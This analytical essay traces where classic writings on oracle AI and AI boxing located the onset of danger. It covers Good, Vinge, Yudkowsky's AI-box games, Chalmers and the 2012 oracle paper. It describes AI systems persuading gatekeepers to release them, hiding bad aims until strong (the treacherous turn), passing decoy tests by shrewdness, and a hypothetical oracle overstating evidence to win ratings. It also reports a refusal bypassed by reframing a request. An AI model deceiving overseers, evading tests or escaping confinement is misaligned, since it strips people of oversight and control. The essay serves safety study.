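# Where the classic writings on oracle AI placed the start of danger

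## What is an oracle AI, and what does it mean to ask where its danger begins?

An oracle AI is an artificial-intelligence system intended to affect the world only through its answers to questions. Whatever follows from an answer happens because a person read it and acted on it. Writers on AI safety have proposed such systems as a precaution, because a very capable machine with control of bank accounts, factories or other computers could do damage directly, while one that can only answer questions seems unable to do damage unless somebody helps.

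When someone asks a phone for the quickest way to the airport, the mapping program compares the possible routes, draws one on the screen and stops. The driver may follow it, ignore it, or notice that it crosses a closed bridge. Holden Karnofsky (2012) used Google Maps as his example of such a program in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research organisation concerned with advanced AI. In the passage, which another reader reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he grants that the program plans routes far better than he can. Google Maps only plans routes, but the oracles that people have argued over since the 1960s would take questions about anything, such as which compound will stop a tumour or what the finance ministry should do next spring.

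The most careful treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), defines an oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, credit the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The statistician I. J. Good had already written of "futuristic oracles" in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He wanted the world to have only one, under the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict. Good's machines would also have housed the "brains" of working robots, so they were not oracles in the later, stricter sense.

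### Confinement and superintelligence

Confinement, or boxing, means restricting a system's physical and information channels so that it cannot act freely. A 2002 web page by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, describes the simplest version, in which the AI runs on sealed hardware with a single line of communication to its original programmers. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers considered a more elaborate version, in which the AI lives in a simulated world and people watch from outside.

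The oracle design is often combined with confinement, but the two are different. "Oracle" describes what the builders meant the system to do, and "confinement" describes what its surroundings allow it to do. An oracle on an open network is still an oracle, though only its design limits it to answering questions. A robot locked in an empty laboratory is confined but is not an oracle.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Good (1966), in an article that Chalmers dates to 1965, called the same thing an "ultraintelligent machine" and defined it as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Chalmers distinguished three levels: "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the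 most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

These levels assume that intelligence is a single quantity by which any two systems can be ranked. Chalmers adopted this explicitly as a simplification, and it's a large one. Google Maps is better than anyone at finding routes but worse than people at nearly everything else, and a real oracle might be superhuman at chemistry but poor at judging what its listeners will believe. A single "level at which danger begins" is therefore a rough notion, and one particular skill may matter much more than average ability.

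The debate over whether such a system could be kept safe runs mainly through eight texts, several of which never rely on the word "oracle":

- 1965: Good argues that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, so long as it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.
- 1993: the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, calls the confinement of superhuman machines impractical.
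- 2002: Yudkowsky plays a confined AI over text chat and tries to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it.
- 2010: Chalmers judges that a superintelligence would almost certainly get out of a virtual world if it wanted to.
- 2012: Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine ways of controlling an oracle and find that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI.
- 2012: Karnofsky recommends "tool AI", software that computes and displays options and leaves the action to its user.
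- 2014: Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, describes the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while weak and turns on its makers once it is strong enough.
- 2019: Eric Drexler, whose earlier case for confining superhuman machines Vinge had already disputed in 1993, proposes to spread general ability over many bounded, task-focused AI services.

### Three meanings of "danger begins"

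The start of danger for an oracle is the lowest level of capability at which it threatens serious harm. A writer who says "threatens" may have any of three conditions in mind.

The most obvious place for danger to begin is harmful behaviour, when the oracle starts to give answers that hurt people, either because the answers are wrong or because they are right and a malicious person asked for them. Anyone who records the questions, answers and consequences can, at least in principle, see this happen.

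Latent danger is harder to see. The system already has aims that would lead to harm if it could succeed, but it does not yet try. An aim need not involve feelings or a conscious wish. It is enough that the system behaves as if it had motives, as Good pointed out that homing missiles do. An oracle with an innocent-looking aim could still be latently dangerous. Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that all oracles would be driven by goals of their own, and LessWrong contributors summarise the reasoning roughly as follows. A system could believe many things, very few of them correct, so a system that reliably arrives at correct beliefs must have some process that selects them. That process amounts to pursuing the goal "have correct beliefs", which more computing power would serve. An oracle could therefore find that it would answer a question more easily if it turned all the matter outside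 its box into computers, killing the people there. The step from selecting correct beliefs to rearranging the world in order to select them better is contestable, and Google Maps is an obvious possible counterexample. But the argument shows how somebody could think an oracle dangerous before it had given a single bad answer.

The remaining condition is the power to cause irreversible harm, whatever the system's goals and past behavior. The entry *Treacherous Turn* on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety, describes Bostrom's idea in terms of this kind of power. In its account, an agent past some level of capability can take what it wants by force and resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

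An example shows how far apart the three can be. Suppose a drug company builds an oracle to answer its chemists' questions and trains it on reviewers' ratings of its answers. Suppose also that the training leaves it aiming at high ratings, which is not quite the same as aiming at true answers. The company improves the oracle every year.

In the first year the oracle knows about as much as a good student. Reviewers can check everything it produces, so the surest way to get a high rating is to be right, and its answers are fine apart from ordinary mistakes. But there is already a latent danger, because the oracle's aim would favour seizing control of the ratings and keeping the reviewers away from them if it could. It has no means of doing so, and its answers show no sign of the danger.

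By the third year the system has more knowledge than the reviewers on certain questions, and on those it can earn a better rating by overstating the evidence for a compound the chemists already like. The harmful behaviour starts here. Patients in a trial take a useless drug, and the company loses a lot of money. Some of those patients may be permanently worse off, but the damage is limited because the chemists find the pattern, withdraw the compound, and retrain the system or switch it off.

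By the sixth year the oracle designs manufacturing processes that no chemist can follow step by step, and the company builds them anyway because the earlier ones worked. From then on the oracle could cause irreversible harm, even if it never does, because an answer could contain something that no one could take back after its release.

In this case the order is aims, then behaviour, then power, with years between them. Small changes would disturb that order. If the oracle were a little better at predicting its reviewers, it could foresee that overstatement would lead to retraining, and overstating would no longer serve its aim. The visible harm would then move from the third year to the sixth or later, and the company would have an excellent safety record until then. This is the pattern of the treacherous turn. If the oracle instead had no bad aim and answered as accurately as it could, it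 could still harm someone in its first year by giving a chemist a wrong dose. By the sixth year it would still have the power to do irreversible harm, because a customer with bad intentions could ask it a question.

Two writers can thus name very different levels at which danger starts without disagreeing, if one is talking about aims and the other about power. The same distinction applies to evidence. Two years of good answers from the company's oracle are good evidence of how it behaves at that level, but rather poor evidence of its aims.

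### Safety claims and scope assumptions

A second distinction is between claiming that weak systems are safe and choosing not to discuss them. Someone who makes a safety claim asserts that oracles below a certain level will not do serious harm, while someone who makes a scope assumption only tells readers which systems the argument is about. If a fairly weak oracle did serious harm tomorrow, the safety claim would be false, but the scope assumption would be unaffected.

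Definitions often contain unstated assumptions about scope. The LessWrong entry defines an oracle AI as a *super-intelligent* system that only answers questions, whereas the one-sentence definition from Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom sets no level of intelligence. Under the LessWrong wording, a modest program that gives out bad medical advice is not an oracle, but its advice could still be harmful.

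A text can describe weaker machines in detail without saying whether they are dangerous. Good spent a paragraph on the possibility that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to settle for machines with only a modicum of intelligence and an immense memory. He expected these machines to transform scientific research and trading, translate languages, and write music and poetry at great speed, most of it uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He neither warned of any danger from them nor offered any assurance about them.

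The logical point underneath is elementary, though people trip over it all the time. "Dangerous if superintelligent" does not imply "safe if not", any more than "a fall from the tenth floor will kill you" implies that the fourth floor is fine. It may help to write it as a pair of bounds. Let $c^*$ be the start of danger, in whichever of the three senses, and let $s$ be the level of superintelligence. An author who shows that systems at level $s$ are dangerous has shown that

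$$c^* \le s,$$

which is an upper bound. It is compatible with danger that begins just below $s$, or far below it. To get a lower bound, $c^* \ge w$ for some weaker level $w$, someone has to argue that systems below $w$ are safe, and that takes a different argument with its own evidence. Only the two together locate the start of danger.

A reader might object that this is too strict, because an author's reasons often indicate what the author thinks about the cases left out. The objection has some merit. Vinge asked his readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with jailers who thought a million times more slowly than they did, and he expected such a prisoner to come up with "helpful advice" that would lead to release. His argument depends on the difference in speed, so it would be odd to cite him as a witness against slow machines. But there may be other reasons to worry about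 slow machines, such as the company oracle's flattering assessments in its third year, which need no great speed.

Some remarks fall between the two kinds. In the dialogue that opens Yudkowsky's page, the character who argues against boxes concedes that one "might work" for a dumber-than-human AI. Chalmers thought confinement had better prospects in the early stages of AI and AI+ than with a superintelligence. These remarks are more than scope assumptions because they make claims about weaker systems, but they are hedged and concern whether a box would hold. A box that holds doesn't make the AI's aims harmless or check the answers people take out of it.

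These writings matter today because people have built something close to an oracle. Chat assistants answer typed questions on almost any subject, and although many also browse the web and run code, which takes them outside the definition, plenty of people use them as they would an oracle. As a result, the old texts are circulating again on both sides of the debate about present assistants. Those who worry can quote Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who wrote that even this limited form of AI "still remains potentially dangerous". After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, one commenter answering a question about Karnofsky's post took the model as evidence that the line between tools and agents is blurry and that agency tends to emerge in any sufficiently capable system. Those who don't worry can reply that Vinge, Yudkowsky and Chalmers were writing about minds beyond any human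 one, which present assistants are not. That is a fair reply, but anyone who wants to use Vinge to show that an assistant is harmless needs a passage where he says something reassuring about slower and duller machines, and his example of jailers who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner doesn't do that.

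## Where did the 2012 oracle paper put the start of danger?

In section 2 of *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume an oracle "of human-equivalent intelligence or beyond". Unlike Vinge, they also reassure readers about weaker machines, writing that "less capable systems are unlikely to pose much of a threat", but they give no reason.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper about AI systems that act only by producing text, summarises the 2012 design as four assumptions. The oracle runs on a single machine that takes up a limited space, its operators can reset it, it gets background information from a read-only module, and its intelligence is at least human. The first three assumptions only set the 2012 paper's scope. The fourth also sets scope, but the paper follows the words "or beyond" with a clause that makes a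 safety claim about the machines it excludes, those with less than human intelligence.

In the notation of the previous section, where $c^*$ is the start of danger, they were claiming that

$$c^* \ge h,$$

with $h$ standing for human-equivalent ability. It is a soft bound. "Unlikely" leaves room for exceptions and "much of" leaves room for smaller harms, so a weak oracle that gave a few patients the wrong dose wouldn't refute it. The authors don't define "threat" either. In their abstract they explain the worry about advanced AI by the power of a superintelligent system to direct the future towards goals that may be flawed, so they probably had harm on that scale in mind. If so, the clause is about power. It offers no assurance about latent danger.

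The clause probably seemed safe to write because people can check the work of a machine that knows less than they do, and can outwit it and switch it off if it misbehaves. That is plausible for one such machine in one laboratory, but it depends on the machine being less capable than its supervisors at the particular things that matter, and on there being enough supervisors. Other passages in the paper give some reason to doubt both.

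Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, write that the problems in the 2012 paper presume a superintelligent system. That sets the level too high, because the paper's assumption also covers human-equivalent oracles, which are not superintelligent. The mistake is understandable, since the paper's most vivid passages are about superhuman persuaders. Kenton and colleagues describe the assumed level correctly and call the 2012 paper foundational for their own, but they drop the assumption so that they can discuss the language models of 2021 as well as more capable ones. They also dispute the perception, which they associate with a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, that systems limited to language can do little serious harm.

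### How much ability is "human-equivalent"?

Armstrong's shorter companion chapter, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (2013), discusses much of the same material but lacks the reassuring clause. It does include an argument about human-level machines, which Armstrong evidently thought would already be very powerful.

Armstrong starts with a computer mind comparable to a human one. Faster hardware would speed it up, and he considers a machine that reasons a thousand times faster than a person. A ten-second pause in a conversation would give it the equivalent of nearly three hours to think about its reply, with a vast store of data to consult. Its owners could train one copy in a skill and then duplicate it as often as they liked. They could save the machine when it was working at its best and reload that version whenever its performance dropped. They could also link copies with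 different skills into a committee, which he thinks no group of humans could out-think.

All of these advantages come from being software, so a machine somewhat below human level would have them too. A con artist might write twenty begging letters a day, while a program that writes them about as well as a mediocre con artist could write a million, each after reading whatever the recipient has posted online. If one letter in ten thousand brings in money, the program finds a hundred victims a day without ever outwitting a clever person. The committee better supports the paper's position, because linking a thousand dull copies that all make the same mistakes probably wouldn't produce a brilliant whole. So speed and copying can make a weak system harmful on a large scale without giving it the kind of power over the future that the paper's abstract describes.

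Armstrong himself remarks that "human level intelligence" may not be a meaningful term for an AI, whose mind could be completely alien. He points out that evolution has made people very good at social and spatial tasks but less good at science. A machine that matched our social skills would therefore probably be far ahead of us technically. The clause about "less capable systems" might or might not cover an oracle that is superhuman at chemistry but poor with people.

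### Narrow oracles

The three authors call domain-limited oracles, which answer questions in only one field, less risky. This adds breadth as a consideration besides level of ability. A domain-limited oracle can be far better than any human in its field and still be nearly harmless. Sarma and Hay give the example of computer algebra systems, programs that work out derivatives, integrals and the like. They regard these as primitive oracles for mathematics, and they think a flaw in one isn't inherently risky so long as people use it only for mathematics.

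If danger depends on breadth as well as ability, a very broad oracle might become dangerous at a modest level of ability, and a very narrow one might never become dangerous. How much narrowness helps also depends on the subject. An oracle that answers only questions about poisons could be more dangerous than an equally narrow one that answers only questions about integrals.

Narrow oracles may not stay separate, either. Sarma and Hay warn that a larger AI system might exploit the defects of a domain-specific oracle inside it, giving the oracle's users answers that are hard to verify and that serve a plan they know nothing about. Armstrong remarks in his chapter that even a human-comparable AI without special technical skills would probably be better than people at working with other software that had them. A simpler possibility, then, is that a general system of middling ability could put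 a chemist's question to a chemistry program, pass the result to a program that plans manufacturing, and write up the outcome in good English. Under the 2012 paper's remarks, the general system might have looked acceptable because it is weak, and the other programs because they are narrow, but the paper contains no rule for judging the combination.

### Manipulation by answers

An oracle that can only talk could still get its way by social engineering, which means deceiving or persuading people into doing something. The three authors think human ability is enough for this, because Yudkowsky had persuaded some of his gatekeepers to release him. That is evidence that danger can begin at human-level ability, but not that it requires human-level ability. The skill a persuader needs depends on the listener, and even clumsy emails persuade some people to send money to strangers.

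The more alarming passages assume a much more capable oracle. In one that Sarma and Hay quote, an advanced oracle offers its keepers a world without poverty, war or disease, so even altruism would not protect them. It also guesses each person's weaknesses and exploits the rivalries between them more skilfully than any human could. Only a superhuman persuader could do that, and the passage doesn't apply to weaker machines.

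Armstrong's chapter lists two further ways for an oracle to get out of control, and they require very different levels of ability. The oracle could supply brilliant technology with a hidden defect. To do this, it would have to know more than the engineers who inspect the design, but it could be mediocre in every other field. Or it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to turn it off, whatever it does. This takes hardly any intelligence. An oracle of middling ability could reach this position by scheduling a country's hospital operations and drug deliveries, if the hospitals had dismissed the people who used to do the scheduling. Dependence is harmless by itself if the schedules are good. But the most likely reason for thinking weak systems safe was that people could always switch them off, and a country that depends on one can't easily do so.

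In the 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also expected that an oracle trained by reward would come to see manipulation as the best way to reach its goal. In this kind of training, people reward the responses they like, and the system changes to produce more of whatever earned rewards. Because the people help determine the reward, the system does better if it learns about them, including their tastes and blind spots. Armstrong writes in the chapter that the training would teach an oracle social engineering skills and how useful they are, and that the oracle would come to model its human trainers extensively.

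This danger has a weak form and a strong form, which require quite different levels of ability. In the weak form, a very simple program can learn that confident answers get better ratings than hesitant ones just from a record of which answers did well. It doesn't need to represent a rater, let alone plan to deceive one. In the strong form, an oracle chooses a particular lie because it predicts how a particular person will react. This requires a good model of people, perhaps as good as a person's own. The 2012 paper is about the strong form. But the weak form can begin far below the human level, and it is enough to produce answers that flatter and mislead, like those of the imaginary drug company's oracle in its third year.

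Kenton and colleagues treat the danger as a matter of degree. They say that if a designer makes mistakes in specifying a system's task, the system could exploit loopholes in its objective or use deceptive and manipulative language. They think the problem may get harder with ability, because a more capable agent could exploit loopholes more efficiently and leave people less time to step in. They also note that nobody can yet define mathematically what it is for an AI to intend something, and that it is unclear whether current systems intend anything. Their account gives no particular reason to expect the trouble to start at the human level.

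Trainers could drop human ratings and score an oracle only on how well its predictions match what actually happens. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from general AI to superintelligence, even this goal gives the oracle an implicit incentive to control the world and to manipulate its users into asking questions with more predictable answers. Suppose users ask an oracle about both tides and elections, and it predicts tides almost perfectly and elections badly. If dull answers about elections make users lose interest and ask about them less, the oracle's average error falls, although it has become no better at predicting anything.

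An oracle has this incentive only if its goal includes doing well on future questions. If the trainers score each answer on its own, the oracle gains nothing by making later questions easier. Armstrong suggests something similar, a high discount rate, which makes later outcomes count for very little in the oracle's goals. Nobody can be sure that a trained system will acquire the short-sighted goal its trainers intended. But the method would either remove this incentive from both weak and strong oracles or leave it in both, so ability affects only how well an oracle can act on the incentive.

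### Owners and rivals

Some of the dangers in the paper come from people rather than from the oracle's own aims. An owner could misuse accurate answers, and the three authors also expected rivals to race to build their own oracles.

An oracle doesn't need any particular level of general intelligence to be misused. Its answers are useful to a malicious owner if they are better, faster or more discreet than what the owner could get elsewhere. A secret police force that wants to sort through ten million letters for signs of dissent needs only a clerk's ability in a great many copies, and it may prefer software because human clerks sometimes refuse or talk to journalists. Even a mediocre oracle can help someone who knows little about a subject. The level at which misuse begins therefore depends on the asker, and human-level intelligence is not a special threshold. Keeping the oracle in a box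 doesn't prevent misuse either, because the box is there to serve the owner.

Designing the answers carefully may not solve the problem. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's assistant Claude Opus 5.5 two requests. Claude refused to suggest ways to make a co-worker unhappy. When the user claimed to expect such treatment from a co-worker and to want to prepare for it, Claude listed the likely tactics with examples, which a bully could also use.

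They then ask whether cleverer advice could help only the honest asker, and for one class of conflicts they prove that it couldn't always do so. In their model a defender and an attacker play a game in which whatever one gains the other loses. Neither can necessarily work out the best strategy alone, and an oracle gives advice that both can read. Let $A_{ij}$ be the defender's payoff when she makes move $i$ and he makes move $j$. Suppose the advice tells her the best way to mix her moves. The attacker can see the set $I$ of moves that she uses, and he can calculate the set $J$ of his own moves that do best against her mixture. In almost all such games the two sets are the same size. His best probabilities $q_j$ must make every move in $I$ equally good for her, so they satisfy

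$$\sum_{j \in J} A_{ij}\, q_j = v \ \text{ for every } i \in I, \qquad \sum_{j \in J} q_j = 1,$$

where $v$ is the value of the game. He has as many equations as unknowns, and solving linear equations is much easier than finding the strategy from nothing. Advice that always gives the defender her best strategy therefore always gives the attacker his.

The result assumes pure conflict, an attacker who can calculate at least as well as the defender, and an oracle that can't tell who is asking. If the oracle could advise the defender in private, the trade-off would disappear. Mattsson and colleagues also construct games in which revealing only part of the truth helps the defender but not the attacker. Still, the oracle in the model has no bad aims, and it needs only the ability to do a calculation that the players can't do themselves, not human-level general intelligence.

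A race depends even less on how capable oracles already are, because people race for what they expect to get. If two governments believe that the first good oracle will decide the next war, each has a reason to cut testing short now, even if both their current systems are weak. The added danger would still come from a more capable oracle that someone had rushed to finish.

### Safeguards and decoys

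The 2012 paper sorts the possible safeguards into three groups, and its authors don't expect all three to weaken in the same way as oracles improve.

The first family of methods, capability control, limits what the oracle can reach and say. Armstrong has a good deal of confidence in crude physical barriers, remarking that an oracle without limbs couldn't kick down a wall. These barriers should hold at any level of intelligence, but they don't stop persuasion, which improves as the oracle becomes more intelligent. Restricting the oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would make manipulation slower but not impossible. He expects least from restricting the information it receives, because a superintelligence could infer a great deal from the questions alone.

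Motivational control means giving the oracle harmless aims. The difficulties are mostly in specifying those aims, and they exist at every level of ability. Training by reward is relatively easy, but nobody can be sure what the system has learned, especially once it is in real use. Explicit rules and goals are easier to check but much harder to write. Greater ability adds at least one problem, which only an oracle that had overtaken physicists could cause. If it discovered a new theory of physics in which electrons don't really exist, rules its programmers had written in terms of the old theory could lose their meaning.

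The remaining family, checks and balances, consists of ways to notice when an oracle starts to behave badly. Armstrong's chapter recommends asking only questions that people could solve themselves, given enough time, and thoroughly checking a random sample of the answers. Suppose the checkers examine a thousand answers and find nothing wrong. If the true rate of bad answers were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls below 5 per cent once $p$ exceeds about 0.3 per cent. That is good enough for most purposes, but it doesn't rule out three thousand bad answers in a million, and an oracle that wanted to deceive its owners might need only one. The method also excludes the answers people most want from a superintelligence, those they couldn't have found themselves.

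The decoy test is the safeguard whose value most clearly depends on how intelligent the oracle is. Testers leave something the oracle would want, such as extra resources or information, where it has been told not to touch it, and wait to see whether it disobeys. The three authors thought this useful in early development but "nearly completely useless" after superintelligence. Armstrong compares it to the Garden of Eden, where the apple is a worthwhile test only while Adam and Eve are dumb.

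The way the test loses its value can be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose a hundred out of a thousand oracles have bad aims. If the bad ones are naive, ninety might take the bait. The other ten would pass along with the nine hundred good ones, so an oracle that passed would have about a 1 per cent chance of being bad. If the bad ones are shrewd, perhaps only five would take the bait. Ninety-five would then pass, and the chance would be over 9 per cent, almost the original 10 per cent. The second result would look better from outside because fewer oracles failed.

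This passage seems to conflict with the clause in section 2 if the clause is read carelessly. Testing an early oracle for betrayal makes sense only if it might already be inclined to betray. The paper evidently assumes that latent danger can exist in systems well below superintelligence that are too naive to hide it. The clause and the decoy test are consistent if the clause is only about power and "early development" means a stage at which the oracle is already roughly human-equivalent. But then the clause gives no assurance that a weaker oracle has good aims. The paper also doesn't say at what level between the naive oracle and the superintelligent one the test stops working, which anyone relying on the test would need to know.

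Armstrong advises designers to assume that any useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers. That level is well above the lower bound in section 2, and most of the 2012 paper's pessimism applies there. Armstrong argues for building oracles anyway because libertarians, communists and religious groups would all want different things from an AI that acted on its own, but could agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. A goal that everyone can describe in the same few words should be easier to build into a machine than all of one group's values. This argument applies at any level of ability, so it doesn't help locate where danger starts. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom conclude in *Thinking inside the box* that an oracle is probably safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

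## Did the confinement writers argue for a superintelligent prisoner or assume one?

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started from an oracle about as able as a person, but most writers on confinement had a far more capable system in mind. Vinge and Chalmers argued that machines would pass quickly from human ability to well beyond it, so a box that could hold only a human-level machine would soon be useless. Yudkowsky's page on his box experiment and Yampolskiy's work on confinement mostly assume from the start that the confined system is superintelligent.

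### Ultraintelligent machines and fast prisoners

The argument for a superintelligent machine came from Good (1966), who wasn't proposing to confine it. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than they could. The better machine could do the same, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. As Gizmodo noted, people who quote him often leave out his condition that the machine be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge's quotation includes the condition, but Chalmers's ends just before it.

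Good had set a different threshold a few years earlier. *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959) said that the explosion would come once a machine was good enough to design a better one, and that it might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. That condition requires only one skill, whereas the later definition requires all of them. A program that wrote excellent AI software but couldn't understand a joke or run a shop would meet the 1959 condition and fall well short of ultraintelligence. So if the danger lies in the explosion, it could begin with a machine that is below human level at most things.

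Vinge's prisoner has an ordinary human mind, and his only advantage is speed. He thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so a year of his thinking takes about half a minute of their time. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity" and guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would give it more than fifty thousand years of thinking.

Vinge used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better as well as faster. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. His best guesses about the future concerned strong superhumanity, but he made his case against boxes with the weak kind. This was sensible, because a box that can't hold a fast human mind is unlikely to hold one that is both fast and better. The dog example also implies that speed alone won't make a dim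 machine brilliant. That doesn't show that a fast, dim machine is harmless, and Vinge didn't claim it did. Nor did he say how much faster than its jailers the prisoner had to be. At a thousandfold advantage, the prisoner could do a year of planning in just under nine hours of its jailers' time, which might still be enough.

Vinge's essay discusses weaker machines in two other places. In the first, he considered building rules into the machine's mind instead of locking it up. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave it clearly less able than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous machines. He was conceding that a safe machine might be possible, but its safety would come from the rules, with lower ability as a side effect. In the second, he imagined that progress in hardware might level off, leaving very powerful computers that never "wake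 up". He thought people would probably see that as a golden age, and also as the end of progress. This was an optimistic view of machines short of superintelligence, but he was describing a whole era and didn't consider whether particular machines in it might do serious harm.

### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised his experiment for people who said they could always refuse to let an AI out, whatever it told them. One person plays the AI and another plays the gatekeeper, who alone decides whether to release it. They talk in a private chat channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide in advance, as firmly as he likes, to refuse. If the AI is still in the box at the end, the person playing it pays the gatekeeper a small sum.

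In March 2002 Yudkowsky played the AI with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and $10 at stake, and in July he played it again with David McFadzean as gatekeeper and $20 at stake. The players had agreed beforehand only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards and said he had followed his side of them in both games. Under these rules the AI's player can't offer the gatekeeper money or anything else of value in the real world, and tricking him into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper can resist with good arguments, bad arguments or flat refusal, and he can drop out of character, as long as he keeps talking.

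Yudkowsky's page gives the players and the stakes and links to the results. According to Arepo's forum post *AI in a box* (2011), both gatekeepers let the AI out, though one had thought it unlikely that he would and the other hadn't thought it possible. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* entry, Yudkowsky ran five games in all and Justin Corwin ran another 26, and the gatekeeper released the AI in some games but not all.

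In these games, Yudkowsky persuaded people who had expected to hold out, though he has a human mind and types at human speed. The argument is that a superintelligence, which thinks both faster and better than a human, would be at least as persuasive, so a human gatekeeper can't be relied on to keep it in. The claim about persuasiveness is doubtful, because it is plausible only if the machine's superiority extends to dealing with people.

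Taken at face value, though, the result doesn't need a superintelligence at all, as the 2012 paper recognised. Let $b$ be the lowest ability at which a system can persuade a lone gatekeeper to release it, and let $h$ again stand for human-equivalent ability. The games suggest that

$$b \le h,$$

yet Yudkowsky used them to support a claim about minds far above $h$. If getting out counts as serious danger, the start of danger $c^*$ is also at or below $h$. The 2012 paper's reassurance about less capable systems amounted to $c^* \ge h$, so the two together would put the start of danger exactly at the human level. This is neater than the evidence allows. The 2012 reassurance was probably about threats to the whole human future, and the games were about getting through a door. A human-level machine that got out might be caught the next morning, or it might copy itself widely and become very hard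 to stop.

The prisoner in these games may also not have been at human level. The rules assume an AI advanced enough to rewrite its own source code, and they let the AI's player decide the results of any test the gatekeeper runs. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the player can say that he has supplied one, and the game treats the cure as real. The human player can therefore draw on imaginary superhuman achievements, while a real human-level machine would have to find the cure. Outsiders can't tell whether any of this mattered in 2002, because the players kept the conversations secret. But the rules make the games weaker evidence about human-level machines than they first appear, and a better model of the superintelligent case that Yudkowsky cared about.

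### Few games, secret transcripts, willing players

The usual objection is that there were very few games. If each gatekeeper has a probability $p$ of giving in, two in a row give in with probability $p^2$, so even if only one gatekeeper in four were persuadable, two releases out of two would happen one time in sixteen. The 2002 games are therefore little evidence of how often boxes fail. But Yudkowsky was answering people who said that no one could persuade them to open the box, and a single release by someone who had said so counts against that position. A laboratory that wanted to know the risk from a human-level machine would need the rate, which takes many more games than two to estimate. Corwin's 26 games help somewhat, although they were played under different conditions.

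The secrecy is harder to defend. Under Yudkowsky's rules, neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. He reasoned that critics who read the conversation would say they wouldn't have been convinced by *that*, and would go on believing themselves immune. He is probably right about many critics, but the secrecy also stops everyone else from checking why the gatekeeper gave in. His reason may be one that would move a real guard, or one that makes sense only in a game between two people interested in the same subject. The programmer Hal Finney suggested, as a partial remedy, that outsiders question the gatekeeper beforehand and publish the exchange. This would show how firmly he was committed, though the conversation that changed his mind would stay private.

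The players also chose themselves. Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who advocated boxes for transhuman AI and couldn't imagine being persuaded. They were the right people to test if the purpose was to refute their confidence, but that confidence didn't show they were hard to persuade. Somebody who seeks out Yudkowsky for a two-hour argument about AI is probably more interested in such arguments than the average guard, who might keep refusing without listening.

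Corwin approached his own subjects and set no time limit, as the LessWrong Wiki records, so his games removed that source of bias. Another remained, because his players knew that nothing terrible would happen if they lost, while a real gatekeeper would have far more to lose than $20. On the other hand, a real superintelligence could offer real benefits, which the rules forbid the person playing the AI to do. It isn't obvious which difference is larger.

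Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence" and let his readers decide whether anecdotes are better than nothing. That seems right for the 2002 games. They give reasonable grounds to distrust a plan that depends on one person's willpower, but they can't show how intelligent an AI must be before such a plan starts to fail.

His short story *That Alien Message* (2008) also uses human beings to stand in for a superintelligence. The people in its world are smarter than real ones, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein instead of one in a million. The stars begin to flicker in a grid, and scientists come to suspect that someone outside their universe is sending a message. After about a month and a half they have received about half a megabyte, and they spend years getting as much physics as they can out of it.

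The description of Rational Animations' film version, *That Alien Message* (2024), presents the story as an illustration of the advantages a superintelligence could have even under tight constraints. The scientists are a whole civilisation with years to think, so they are closer to Vinge's fast prisoner than to a new kind of mind. The story is a good argument against trusting a box merely because little information gets into it, but the argument depends on the scientists being both brilliant and numerous. A single mediocre reader would probably have learned nothing from the same half megabyte, and the story doesn't show how good a reader has to be before so little information becomes dangerous.

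### What Chalmers's early systems could and couldn't do

Chalmers was the most explicit of these writers about levels of machine intelligence. According to a blogger's report of one of his talks, *The leakproof singularity* (2009), he argued that machines should evolve inside a virtual world that people monitor, where machines above the human level would appear, followed by superintelligences. He thought this was both the safest and the most plausible route. By the following year he had nearly given up hope of confining a superintelligence there.

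In his 2010 paper, Chalmers expected confinement to become harder as machines became more intelligent. He expected that people could watch early systems without handing over control for at least an initial period, so long as the designers avoided communicating with the machines and gave them little information about us. He thought that a machine somewhat above the best humans could presumably persuade people to give it access to their world if it could talk to them, and that this would be straightforward for a superintelligence.

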